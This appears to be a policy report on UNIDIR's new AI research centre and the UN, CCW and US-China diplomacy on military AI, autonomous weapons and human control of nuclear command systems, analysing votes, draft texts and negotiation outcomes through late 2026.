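UNIDIR has steadily published AI research since the middle of June. It is hard to tell exactly how much of it is the Centre's. The report on quantum technology, for example, credits the Security and Technology Programme. But UNIDIR called the Centre the "umbrella" for its AI work, so it is reasonable to include all of it.

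| Subject | Status in early December 2026 | Earlier work behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Three reports on the 2025 conference | Published 16 June | Conference, March 2025 |
| Quantum technology and AI | Published 23 July | Webinars, November 2025 |
| Lessons from cyberspace norms | Published 18 September | Unclear |
| Faith-based perspectives | Published 2 October | Meeting, 12 June 2026 |
| Agentic AI | Published 5 November | Event, October 2025 |
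| AI and biosecurity | Announced in June, no report yet | Event, February 2026 |

Research takes time and the Centre is less than six months old, so work that predates it is not a weakness in itself. But these reports cannot show whether opening the Centre has made UNIDIR more productive. UNIDIR's output in 2027 will be a better test.

The three conference reports cover governance, technology and uses of AI as participants discussed them in March 2025. In the governance report, UNIDIR (2026) records where participants agreed, where there was tension and what remained unresolved, so that readers can compare later conferences with the first. This is a good idea, but the reports came out two days before the next conference and almost 15 months after the event, which is a long time in AI. Any change between conferences could also come from different people attending.

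**Quantum technology and AI.** Quantum computers store information in very fragile physical states, which could make them much faster at certain problems. *Entangled Frontiers* (He, 2026) explains how quantum technology and AI might help each other and what armies could do with the result. It describes most military uses as "highly speculative". The best quantum processors of one common type make errors in roughly 0.1% to 1% of basic operations. Useful work in chemistry would probably require an error rate of about 0.0001%, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times lower. AI may help to find and correct the errors.

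Navigation is much closer to practical use. Quantum sensors can detect small variations in the Earth's magnetic field, and AI can remove the background noise from the readings. An aircraft could then work out its position even if an enemy had jammed its satellite signals. He writes that such systems are starting to reach the market, and in a footnote he credits this information to an executive at SandboxAQ, a company that sells one. The claim may well be right, but a customer's test results would be stronger evidence.

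The primer sensibly proposes no rules, because the technology is at such an early stage. But it warns that combining the two technologies could worsen the problems armies already have in predicting and explaining military AI.

**Lessons from cyberspace.** In 2015, government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, such as not knowingly damaging another country's critical infrastructure. UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026) looks for lessons that could apply to military AI, including on accountability and building confidence. One promising example is a list of officials whom other governments can contact during a cyber incident. According to Global Issues, in September the United States proposed a similar mechanism for it and China to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

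The comparison has limits, because norms about how an army uses its own tools will be harder to monitor than norms about attacks on others. A country usually notices when a cyberattack shuts down its power stations, even if it cannot prove who was responsible, but it has no comparable way to tell that a rival's officers have stopped checking the targets their software proposes.

UNIDIR's *Faith-Based Perspectives on AI, Security and Ethics* (2026) came out of a single 90-minute meeting in Geneva, which cannot establish what the world's religions think about military AI. Digital Watch's *Inter-faith dialogue on artificial intelligence, security and ethics* (2026) lists the meeting's themes as human dignity, accountability, trust, responsibility and shared values.

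The subject is still relevant to the Centre. In New York, Geiss asked whether we will "let machines target and kill human beings", a question that cannot be fully settled by better engineering. Someone who believes that a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity will object even if the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier, so diplomats who treat the objection as a concern about error rates will misunderstand it.

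Persi Paoli named agentic AI as a research priority in June, and UNIDIR published its report less than five months later. UNIDIR's *From intelligence to agency* (2025) defines agentic AI as systems that act autonomously to achieve objectives. For example, an agent told to resupply a unit might check the stocks, choose the vehicles, plan the route and send the orders, whereas a chatbot might tell an officer which roads are flooded.

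A small error rate matters more when a task has many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and nobody catches its mistakes, it will complete a 20-step task without error only about 67% of the time. Agents can sometimes correct their own mistakes, so the actual figure could be higher. But an officer who sees only the final order may not know which step went wrong. In the new report, UNIDIR covers what agents can do, the risks to international security and possible safeguards.

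The Centre's work on biosecurity is at an earlier stage. In June, Persi Paoli included biosecurity among the fields the Centre would study. The concern is that AI useful for designing medicines could also help someone make a biological weapon. UNIDIR had already scheduled an event in February on advanced AI and the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. It planned two more events for August on science and technology under the convention, though neither had AI in its title. UNIDIR has a separate programme on weapons of mass destruction, so the Centre will probably need to share the biosecurity work with colleagues there.

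## How do the UN's talks on AI in the military domain work, and what can the Centre add?

The UN's talks on AI in the military domain follow a yearly cycle. Each autumn the First Committee and then the full General Assembly vote on a resolution, which sets a task for the next year, such as a report or a meeting. The results go back to the committee the following autumn. States have not begun to negotiate rules, and they disagree about whether they ever should.

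The Centre has no formal role in this cycle. UNODA organises the meetings and governments make the decisions, so UNIDIR can only offer help with the work between meetings.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | The Assembly adopts resolution 79/239, its first on the subject |
| June 2025 | Guterres publishes the report that the Assembly requested |
| 6 November 2025 | The First Committee approves a second resolution |
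| 1 December 2025 | The Assembly adopts it as resolution 80/58 |
| 15–17 June 2026 | States hold the informal exchanges in Geneva |
| Autumn 2026 | UNODA's summary of the exchanges is due at the First Committee |

### The first resolution and the Secretary-General's report

The Netherlands and South Korea, which had hosted the first two REAIM summits, brought the subject to the General Assembly in 2024. The Assembly adopted their resolution in December by 159 votes to 2, with five abstentions. The United States voted in favour, and Russia and North Korea voted against.

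The Assembly asked Guterres to collect the views of governments and others and report back. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin call the result the Secretary-General's first report on AI in the military domain in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. Guterres set out the views he had received and his own conclusions on the opportunities and dangers, existing proposals for rules, and next steps. His main recommendation was that states start a dedicated UN process on the whole subject, open to all states.

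A Secretary-General cannot start such a process himself, but his report gave governments a common text to discuss. Russia voted against the resolution that led to the report, but its delegate told the First Committee in November 2025 that Russia had sent a substantial submission for it (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). The transcript is automatically generated and contains errors, but the votes Russia announced in it match the official record where the two can be compared.

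### What the sponsors want

The Dutch and South Korean governments have asked for much less than Guterres recommended. The Dutch delegate told the committee that some states were ready to move quickly while others were still working out their national policies. The sponsors therefore proposed going step by step, and the delegate said they did not "presume a fixed endpoint".

In *UNGA 1C80*, an earlier Dutch government statement to the same session, the country's disarmament ambassador said that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" but do the opposite in the wrong ones. The Netherlands wants AI systems to be designed and used responsibly throughout their life, in line with international law. South Korea's delegate spoke of establishing principles for responsible use and argued that the First Committee should play an important part in this. South Korea had also convened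 a Security Council debate on AI in September 2025, which drew about 80 member states and observers.

The gradual approach makes it easy to vote yes, because a government with no policy on military AI can support a meeting without deciding whether it wants a treaty. But without an agreed goal, the meetings can go on for years, and neither sponsor told the committee how much shared understanding would be enough to start negotiating.

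### The 2025 resolution

The main addition in the 2025 text was the three-day meeting that became the informal exchanges. Under the two paragraphs that created it, which UNODA reproduces, states were to discuss Guterres's conclusions, including possible next steps. International organisations, the Red Cross, academics, civil society and industry could take part fully. UNODA would support the meeting and write a factual summary for the First Committee's next session.

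Before the vote, the committee's secretary read out the expected costs, which total $77,600: $65,700 for interpretation and documents, $9,500 for two UNODA officials' travel, and $2,400 for a sound technician. The meeting would last 18 hours in total, with two three-hour sessions a day. If each of the UN's 193 members had spoken for five minutes, they would have used about 16 of those hours. Not every member attended, but a meeting of this length leaves little time to work through disagreements, let alone draft a text.

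The committee approved the resolution on 6 November by 163 votes to 5, with five abstentions, according to the official UN record. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. Some accounts give the committee's yes votes as 166. The vote in the full Assembly was 167 to 5, according to a UN press release.

Support in the Assembly therefore rose by eight votes even though the United States changed sides. Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada and most of NATO's European members voted yes and co-sponsored the text. So did Switzerland and Pakistan, the two governments most visibly associated with the Centre. Lee's *Two ROK-led resolutions simultaneously adopted at UNGA 1st committee* relays an announcement by South Korea's foreign ministry, which stressed the "overwhelming support".

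### Why the United States changed its vote

The American delegation said the resolution risked starting down a path towards "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) connects this objection with President Trump's call for the United States to win a race for dominance in AI, and with the technology industry's claim that even mild international controls would hold back advanced models. President Biden was still in office for the earlier vote, in 2024.

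The American delegation was objecting to where the talks might lead. Guterres had recommended a dedicated process, and the resolution's sponsors had left the endpoint open. A government determined to avoid any international control over AI therefore had some reason to object early, before the process gained supporters and established routines. The objection is hard to defend as a description of the resolution itself, which set up three days of talks and a summary and could not oblige any state to do anything.

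Any delegation can ask the committee to vote on a paragraph separately, which lets a state record exactly which paragraphs it dislikes. The committee held 14 such votes and kept every paragraph. The table shows four of these votes. Its descriptions of the paragraphs' subjects rely mostly on what Russia's delegate said about each one.

| Subject of the paragraph | For–against–abstaining | United States | Russia |
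|---|---|---|---|
| International law, including human rights law, applies | 144–1–12 | Against | Abstained |
| Risks of military AI | 148–1–7 | Against | Abstained |
| "Responsible" use | 147–2–8 | Abstained | Against |
| REAIM and regional meetings | 146–0–10 | Abstained | Abstained |

The United States was the only country to vote against the paragraph on international law. It may have objected to the reference to human rights, since it has long resisted applying human rights law to armed conflict, or it may have opposed the whole text as a matter of policy. The vote does not mean that it rejects the laws of war. It was still a setback for the sponsors, because the claim that existing law already covers military AI is one of the least ambitious a resolution can make.

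### Russia's objections

Russia and the United States voted the same way on the resolution as a whole but gave different reasons. Russia's delegate called the draft an attempt to promote "an exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of responsible use. He said that the criteria behind this idea, that AI should be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy, were unknown to international humanitarian law and lacked consensus. He also objected to the references to REAIM and to the participation of companies and civil society.

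The complaint about Western influence has some basis, since about two thirds of the 64 sponsors were European. But the rest included Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan, and China voted for both paragraphs on responsible use that Russia and Iran opposed. This support makes it hard to call the approach exclusively Western, even if Western governments did much of the drafting.

Russia also considered it unacceptable to exaggerate the risks. Its delegate argued that AI could make weapons more effective and reduce errors and miscalculation. The USS *Vincennes* disaster makes this plausible, because the ship's computer had recorded correct data on the airliner and the crew misread it. But that is a reason to discuss benefits as well as risks, which the resolution already did.

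His objections to the meeting were more practical. He said states could discuss military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission at no extra cost. He also said the draft left too much open, including how observers would take part, what status the final report would have and who would approve it. He warned that the meeting might be like the consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025, where in his view a limited number of states had repeated well-known positions.

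The argument about cost is weak, since $77,600 is a small sum even for a UN short of cash. The choice of forum matters more, because the Disarmament Commission makes recommendations by consensus, and moving the subject there would have given every member, including Russia, a veto over the outcome. But the warning about repetition was reasonable, and 18 hours of statements was unlikely to change many governments' minds.

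Two other countries, Belarus and Iran, planned to abstain and raised objections that research might help to answer. Belarus said the text did not clearly define its key concepts. Iran thought it premature to say that international law fully applied to AI and wanted a comprehensive and inclusive study first. Iran also worried that a few countries might monopolise the technology, and it saw the word "responsible" as a possible pretext for restricting everyone else. That suspicion is about who would apply the word, so a better definition would not remove it.

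### What states agreed and disputed in June 2026

Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that experts at the informal exchanges briefed participants on current uses of military AI, including the Maven system that American forces had used to identify targets in Iran. The United States did not attend, so no American official was there to answer questions about Maven. Russia attended, although it had voted against holding the meeting.

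Many governments and civil society groups shared Geiss's worries about rushed decisions, software errors and escalation. Participants also feared that civilians would die unnecessarily and that armies would find it harder to comply with humanitarian law. Many insisted that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Klare describes what "many" or "numerous" participants said, but nobody voted, so the extent of the agreement is unclear. A government that stayed silent may have agreed, or may have had no instructions from its capital.

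States disagreed most about what to do. The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting systems to non-binding measures, such as exchanging information or pledging to keep AI out of decisions involved in killing people. Russia adamantly opposed anything binding, and the participants did not reach a consensus.

The voluntary pledge was a demanding proposal, though non-binding. Taken literally, it would rule out software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, because the ranking is part of a decision to kill. An army that kept the pledge would have to give up Maven or change it radically, so it would lose almost as much as under the binding ban. The main difference is that other states would have no legal complaint if the army broke the pledge. Information exchanges would require far less of governments, so they are a more likely next step.

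Participants largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states use the coming months to think about follow-up steps for the Assembly to discuss in the autumn. This cautious result partly confirmed Russia's prediction, since the meeting did not settle the main dispute. However, it was the first UN meeting of its kind, and it probably gave many smaller delegations a rare chance to question experts on the subject.

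### UNODA's summary and the autumn 2026 session

The exchanges had no negotiated outcome. Their official product is a summary by UNODA. The Assembly said the summary must be "factual", so UNODA's staff can record that some states wanted a ban and others opposed one, but they cannot recommend either course. The paragraphs that created the meeting don't require states to approve the summary. No single government can therefore block it, but none has accepted it as a basis for further work.

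The First Committee was meeting again by mid-October. It also hears from some organisations that have no vote, such as the ICRC, whose *Statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee* (2026) was delivered by Laurent Gisel on 14 October.

It is unclear what the committee decided about military AI this autumn. No text or vote for a successor to resolution 80/58 has turned up, but that is only weak evidence that there was none, because both sponsors had promised to continue and the June meeting had given them a reason to. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, refers to a separate resolution on a narrower subject. It is easy to mistake for the missing result because 163 states also supported the military AI text in committee in 2025.

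If a successor exists, its most important part will be the task it sets for 2027. Another round of informal exchanges would continue the sponsors' gradual approach. A formal working group with a mandate to produce recommendations would be a much larger step, closer to the process Guterres proposed. A request for only another report would probably mean the talks had lost some momentum.

### Where the Centre fits

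UNIDIR timed the Centre's opening well. The breakfast briefing came before the last day's exchanges and the evening reception came after them, so a delegate could easily attend all three.

UNIDIR had planned the Centre's launch in advance. The Centre did not result from a decision by states at the June exchanges, though the timing could suggest that. It doesn't negotiate, but its staff can work during the long gaps between official meetings.

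The months after June were an early test of the Centre, because Song had asked states to think about the next steps before the autumn and a small foreign ministry might well need help with that. UNIDIR's September report on lessons from cyberspace norms came out a few weeks before the committee's session and was relevant to the proposal for information exchanges. It was probably the Centre's most useful contribution at that point, though there is no sign yet of how many delegations used it.

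The Forum came too late to have much influence on this year's resolution. In 2025 the sponsors introduced their draft on 14 October. If they kept to a similar timetable in 2026, they submitted the text about a week before the Forum's announced launch on 22 October. Delegations can still revise a draft until the vote, but they would not have had time to consult a new body and rewrite it. The first session the Forum could realistically help to prepare is the one in autumn 2027.

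Some of the disputes are also better suited to research than others. The planned AI security lexicon could answer part of Belarus's complaint about undefined concepts. A study of how existing law applies to particular systems would give Iran some of what it asked for, although Iran might insist that governments control it. Research can also show whether Russia or the sponsors are closer to the truth about errors, for example by comparing how often officers choose the wrong target with and without the software.

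Research cannot settle whether states should accept binding limits on military AI, because governments that agree on every technical fact can still want different things. Some expect to gain from the technology, and others expect it to be used against them.

UNIDIR may have better access to the United States and Russia, the two main opponents of resolution 80/58, than the official talks do. Both gave money to UNIDIR in early 2026, soon after voting against the resolution, which suggests that neither government objects to the institute itself. A Russian diplomat also spoke at the June conference, alongside companies and civil society, although Russia had opposed including such groups in the official exchanges.

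The access has limits. No American diplomat appeared on the conference agenda, and UNIDIR's description of the Centre as a "global, permanent platform dedicated to advancing AI governance" may not help, because it sounds rather like what the American delegation said it feared, even though the Centre controls nothing. Russia could also repeat its complaint about Western influence, since European governments and the European Union provide most of UNIDIR's voluntary funding.

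### How UNIDIR's research reaches the talks

UNIDIR was trying to influence this process before the Centre existed. In July 2025 it published a road map for policy on military AI. The title included the full name of the General Assembly's resolution, so the road map was evidently meant for the diplomats working on that text. The road map came out a month after Guterres's report and about three months before the sponsors introduced their new draft, when governments were deciding what to ask for next.

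Ideas from this kind of research can enter a resolution in several ways. A diplomat may read the research and use an argument from it in the sponsors' consultations. UNIDIR's staff can present it at one of their regular briefings, or a ministry can use it to write instructions for its delegation in New York. In each case a government has to adopt the idea, because UNIDIR cannot submit a draft or propose an amendment. The text of the resolution will not show where the idea came from.

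This makes the road map's effect very hard to measure. When the Dutch delegate introduced the 2025 draft, he said that feedback from bilateral talks, smaller groups, a core group of states and open consultations had helped shape it, and he welcomed Guterres's report. Neither he nor his South Korean colleague mentioned UNIDIR. This is weak evidence that the road map had no influence, since diplomats introducing a draft rarely list what they have read, and some members of the core group may have used it.

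The resolution's main new idea, a short meeting open to outsiders, cannot be clearly traced to UNIDIR either. States had already held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in May 2025, which gave the sponsors a recent model. Guterres had also called for a dedicated process. Even if the road map contains a similar recommendation, a reader could not tell whether the sponsors took the idea from there, from one of these other sources, or from their own experience with REAIM.

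UNIDIR could make its influence easier to judge by publishing a short list of specific proposals before the drafting begins, then checking which appear in the sponsors' first draft and asking the delegations where they found them. A proposal with distinctive wording would be the best test. For example, if the lexicon came out by the summer of 2027 and the sponsors then used one of its definitions in their October draft, that would be fairly convincing evidence of UNIDIR's influence.

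## Where do the talks on autonomous weapons and nuclear command stand?

States have not agreed on binding rules for either subject. On 21 November 2026 the CCW's members gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it will be a treaty. On nuclear weapons, the General Assembly has called for humans to keep control of command systems that use AI, over the opposition of the United States, Russia, Britain and France. UNIDIR can supply research to both discussions but has no vote in either.

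### The expert group and the power to block

The CCW is a general treaty to which states add protocols on particular kinds of weapons. Each protocol binds the states that accept it. There are five so far, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Most supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want it to be a sixth protocol.

CCW members have discussed the idea since 2016 in an expert group made up of government delegates and open to every member. In 2023 the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging its nature, according to the United Nations (2025). The word "instrument" is deliberately broad, so the elements could be used in either a treaty or a voluntary declaration.

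Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, wrote a draft in 2024 and revised it as the talks went on, so diplomats call it the "rolling text". The group had 30 days of formal meetings over three years to work on it.

The group decides by consensus, without voting. Any delegate can object to a word in the draft, and disputed words usually go into square brackets until the objection is withdrawn or the words are deleted. A state may be able to get a sentence removed just by threatening to reject the whole document. The group's report then goes to a meeting of all CCW members, who also decide by consensus, so a government that gave way in the group can object again there.

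### What the draft would ban and restrict

The 18 December 2025 version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) uses much the same definition of an autonomous weapon as the one given earlier, but adds that a weapon still counts if a person set the target description beforehand. The draft would therefore cover a drone that searches for tanks by comparing its sensor data with a stored description.

The draft contains three main prohibitions on use. States could not use an autonomous weapon:

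- that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering or otherwise cannot comply with humanitarian law;
- if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires;
- to attack civilians or civilian objects.

States would also have to refrain from making, buying or transferring weapons that could never be used lawfully, except for small numbers kept for training and countermeasures.

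Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide this, the draft says, states should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that the weapon can be switched off in time. They should also prevent it from significantly changing its own mission, for example by learning during flight.

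Suppose an army sends the tank-hunting drone over a stretch of desert for 30 minutes, with permission to strike twice. If the commander knows there are no civilian vehicles in the area and can call the drone back, the mission would probably be acceptable. If the same drone circled a town for two days, the commander could not know what would drive past on the second day, and the mission might well fall under the second prohibition.

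The draft sets no maximum time or area, so armies would have to judge the many cases between these two. Its bans would also change less than they appear to, because it is already illegal to attack civilians with any weapon or to use an indiscriminate one. The measures for human control are newer, but the draft introduces most of them with "should". A binding protocol could turn those measures into duties, which is much of what the two sides are arguing about.

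### The August appeal and the September cuts

On 25 August, a week before the group's last session, Guterres and the Red Cross president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for a treaty. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, they warned that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines. They had made a similar call before, and ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* quotes them as saying that the risks had since intensified. In the text published by the ICRC, they called the CCW's November conference "the clearest path available" to negotiations.

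The appeal went further than the December draft, which did not ban outright the use of autonomous weapons to attack people and only advised restricting the weapons to "military objects". In a working paper the same month, the ICRC (2026) wrote that the latest draft reflected areas of agreement and fulfilled the group's mandate, but that any treaty would need several more critical elements.

The text then became weaker. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reports that diplomats were still telling Reuters on the last day, 4 September, that opposition from the two countries made an agreement doubtful. The Washington Post, citing documents and three people familiar with the talks, reported that the US and Russian delegations spent nearly 15 hours that day revising the document behind closed doors, after the UN had turned off its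 cameras and observers had been told to leave. IANS relayed the Post's account in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026).

The Post and Human Rights Watch reported that these provisions had gone:

- that autonomous weapons must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- that humans must review targets identified by AI before an attack;
- that users must take ethical considerations into account;
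- that people must be able to explain and trace how a system reached a decision;
- references to the design and development of the weapons.

The Austrian delegate largely confirmed this a week later, without naming anyone. According to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties, the delegate complained of important paragraphs deleted and last-minute changes by "a few delegations".

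Traceability may be the most serious loss. If a drone destroys a bus, investigators need records to tell whether the sensor misread the vehicle, the commander set too wide an area or an enemy deceived the software. Without those records, it is very hard to hold anyone responsible or fix the fault. The loss of design and development matters because companies make their decisions at those stages, so UNIDIR's voluntary industry framework may end up covering what the CCW text leaves out.

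The group kept the principle that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law. In den Bosch called the result monumental and pointed out that states had agreed on a description of the weapons, measures to reduce risk and provisions on accountability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) is more critical but still treats the final text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

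States agreed on the wording but not on what it requires. The subtitle of EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), "Consensus Without Agreement?", seems to describe this fairly. Türkiye said on the record that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control, according to a United Nations transcript. It also opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

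### The General Assembly's votes

One state cannot block a text in the General Assembly. In 2025 the First Committee approved a resolution on autonomous weapons by 156 votes to 5, and the Assembly then adopted it as resolution 80/57. A separate resolution, 80/58, covers military AI more broadly.

The UN General Assembly called on the CCW's members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The wording sets no date for negotiations and does not require them to produce a treaty. Some governments wanted to move faster. In September 2025, 42 states had declared themselves ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025).

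Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a new resolution on 29 October 2026. That was seven more than in committee the year before, and the vote came less than three weeks before the CCW conference.

The 163 states that voted for the resolution do not necessarily all support a treaty, since a government can vote for a resolution because it wants the talks to continue, without having decided what they should produce. During the November conference, campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Part of the difference comes from membership, since the CCW has 128 parties and the UN has 193 members.

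### What the November conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. It gave the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons. States will decide later whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

People who disagree about the outcome describe it in the same way, so the evidence for this is good. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, announced a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument". Ziegler (2026) reproduces the ministry's release in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites the draft final document for the two-year mandate and adds that states put off the question of legal form. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack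 of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a treaty.

The reports that called the result unclear were probably published before it was settled. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) appeared on Friday at 16:18 Geneva time, and delegates were still changing the mandate about 11 hours later. The article relied on a draft report that already recorded a final declaration as adopted but left out what the expert group would do.

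*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that wants a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but his description of the final wording agrees with the other reports. The task proposed for the expert group changed as follows.

| When | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early October, proposal by seven countries | Negotiate for 25 days and submit a draft protocol in 2027 |
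| 23 October, proposal by the committee's chair | Negotiate for 30 days and complete a draft protocol by 2028 |
| Friday 20 November, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday 21 November, about 2:00 | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday 21 November, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

The seven countries were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed a 2028 deadline.

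The removal of "protocol" and "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than the change from "negotiate" to "elaborate", which drew much of the criticism. Delegates who draft a text together will bargain over it whichever verb the mandate uses. But "protocol" would have meant a binding text, and "prohibitions and restrictions" would have required it to forbid something. Without those terms, the group could fulfil its mandate by writing a list of good practices.

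Russia was the most open opponent. It blocked the agenda on the first day, objecting to the participation of observers including the European Union and civil society groups, and the talks continued informally. On the last night it reportedly rejected the wording "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". The United States supported more work by consensus, but towards a non-binding text.

Russia argues that humanitarian law already applies fully to these weapons. At the September preparatory meeting, its delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and said that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. Russia is right that existing law applies, and the rolling text affirms this too. But the law doesn't specify how long a drone may search for targets or how many it may strike before a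 person checks again. The main reason to write more specific rules is that two armies could set very different limits and both claim to follow the law.

Treaty supporters made most of the concessions, partly because the expert group's mandate was ending. If the conference had reached no agreement, the group would have had no mandate for 2027, and governments that want rules had more to lose from that than those that don't.

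Still, Russia also had something to lose if the Geneva talks collapsed. In September its delegate called the CCW the best platform for the subject and said that taking it elsewhere would be counterproductive. A collapse would have strengthened the case for moving the talks, so the majority may have had more leverage than it used.

### How much progress is this?

The new mandate is a modest step forward because the group will now work on an instrument, rather than on elements of one, with 2028 as the target. Izumi Nakamitsu, the head of UNODA, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could view it less favorably, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that technology "is moving faster than diplomacy."

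The conference left the veto in place. The expert group will write its text by consensus, and the 2028 meeting due to take up the subject will also decide by consensus. Russia or the United States could therefore block the text, its legal form, or both. A treaty through this route requires at least two governments to change policy.

Some campaigners have already concluded that it will not happen. Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) calls for taking the issue elsewhere, and Løvold agrees. Governments have done this before. They negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions outside the CCW, so no single state could block them, but Russia and the United States joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could be much stronger than anything the CCW produces but leave out two of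 the most important armies. In September, Britain and China both still wanted to work within the CCW.

### UNIDIR's part in the CCW talks

UNIDIR has a fairly clear opportunity to help over the next two years. Its collection of scenarios on autonomous weapons and the laws of war would be a good way to test a draft. Delegates could apply a proposed limit to ten realistic missions and see whether they agree on which ones it forbids. Where they disagreed, they would know the wording was unclear before anyone had to defend it in public.

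UNIDIR may have little access when governments make the decisive changes. They made those in September and November in closed sessions, and the reports on the sessions do not mention UNIDIR. The planned AI security lexicon would have been little help on the final night. The Russian delegates understood the word "negotiate", but according to Løvold, their head of delegation reportedly said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept it.

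### Human control of nuclear weapons

Resolution 80/23 deals with AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems include the satellites and radars that detect incoming missiles, the computers that interpret the signals, the officers who brief the leader on the options, and the secure links that carry the order to the forces. The resolution calls for humans to keep control of such systems where they use AI. The General Assembly adopted it in 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, a much narrower majority than those for the resolutions on autonomous weapons.

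The four nuclear powers that voted against it do not argue that a machine should decide to launch. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to decisions on using nuclear weapons. Russia's delegate in Geneva said human control of autonomous weapons was important for complying with the law.

They more likely object to the General Assembly setting the terms. A government can word its own promise to suit its forces and change it later. A resolution comes mostly from states without nuclear weapons, many of which want to abolish them, and it can lead to questions about systems that the nuclear powers keep secret. The votes also fit what two of the four have said on related subjects. Russia wants each state to choose its own form of human control, and the American delegation opposed resolution 80/58 as a step towards centralised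 control of AI. Britain and France supported that resolution, so a general dislike of UN talks on AI cannot explain their votes, which probably had to do with the nuclear subject itself.

The promise is narrower than the Assembly's demand. A government can reserve the launch decision for its president and still let AI filter the warnings the president relies on. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. The human judgement that mattered came several steps before any launch decision, which someone else would have made, and a promise limited to that final decision would not protect it.

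The 2022 promise by the three Western powers is wider than that, since it also covers actions that inform the decision. But it is hard to check, because inspectors can count missiles but can't see from outside whether a program is ranking warnings, and no government is likely to show its warning software to a rival. The simulated crises described earlier suggest why the advisory stage deserves attention, though nobody has shown that any state uses a language model at that stage.

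UNIDIR has a programme on weapons of mass destruction as well as the Centre, so it has staff who know both AI and nuclear weapons. Using only public information, they could map the steps from a first warning to a launch order and propose where a person should be able to stop the process. They have no access to the real systems, and there are no treaty negotiations on nuclear command where they could submit the result, so the nuclear powers would have to take up the idea themselves.

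### What the United States and China have said

The United States and China have gone further with each other than either has at the UN, although they have published very little detail. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their political statement included no way to verify compliance.

In September 2026, after a summit between President Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while the Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026).

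US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. If both sides meant it, the commitment would be remarkable, because it covers all military decisions and not only nuclear ones. But "involved" is weaker than "in control". An officer who approves 80 targets an hour is involved in every strike, but has an average of only 45 seconds to consider each one.

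The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Trump ordered an update in June, but the Pentagon had not released it by late September. The new directive will be better evidence of what the United States means by human involvement than a remark made after a summit.

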